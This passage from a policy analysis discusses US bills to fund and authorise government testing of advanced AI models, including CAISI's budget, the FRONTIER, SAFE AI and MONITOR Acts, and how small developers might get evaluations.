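More money would help small developers only if some of it went to them. On June 25 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money through its normal budget process. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to the $100 million he favours, then withdrew it so members could settle the number later. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many critical technical experts CAISI could hire.

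Under IFP's cost assumptions, $20 million would pay for about 44 staff positions and $100 million for about 220. CAISI could easily use the extra staff to test the leading models for longer. Congress could prevent this by requiring it to run a minimum number of tests for small developers.

Going further and putting small developers first would be hard to justify. In the earlier queue example, they waited 19 months behind the large labs. If they went first, they would wait about nine days, but the large labs would wait almost six months, and governments would learn about the most dangerous new abilities much too late.

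It would be more realistic to set aside two or three full tests a year for small developers whose models did worryingly well in screening. The institute could give any unused places to other developers. Like the EU's priority for small companies in its sandboxes, the rule would need a definition of "small". A limit on staff alone could let startups with billions in funding take every place, whereas a limit on total funding would leave more room for university labs.

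An institute could also publish a contact address, a list of what to send and a deadline for its decision. This would take very little work, and even a refusal would be useful because the developer could stop waiting.

### Where the American bills stand

Most of the 2026 proposals would help governments learn more about the leading models, whether or not small developers could get a test.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
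|---|---|---|
| House bill on CAISI | Put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year | The House science committee approved it in June |
| S. 3952 | Put CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | License private verifiers | Original version in committee, revised version released |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
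| MONITOR Act | Require approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced in the Senate |
| Cantwell's framework | Have NIST set standards, with continuous government and private testing | Principles only |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Let the government block unsafe models | Draft reported in September |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

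Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compared. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The other two bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would leave testing to private organisations. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the Senate negotiators' draft would also make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and would override state AI laws.

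Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and other organisations in asking the Senate to require independent evaluations. They argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. The argument is strong for a company that might hide a dangerous result, but weaker for a university lab that is asking for its model to be tested.

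It is also unclear which developers a requirement would cover. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced MONITOR, wanted to require independent monitors for "all companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but his bill covers advanced models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compute threshold for compulsory testing at the Department of Energy in an earlier bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Most small developers would fall below such a threshold. As with a British law, compulsory tests could also crowd out voluntary ones.

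This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control, which could make Cantwell chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Her framework calls for standards that address open-source models, so a bill based on it could affect small developers more than a bill whose requirements depend on company size.
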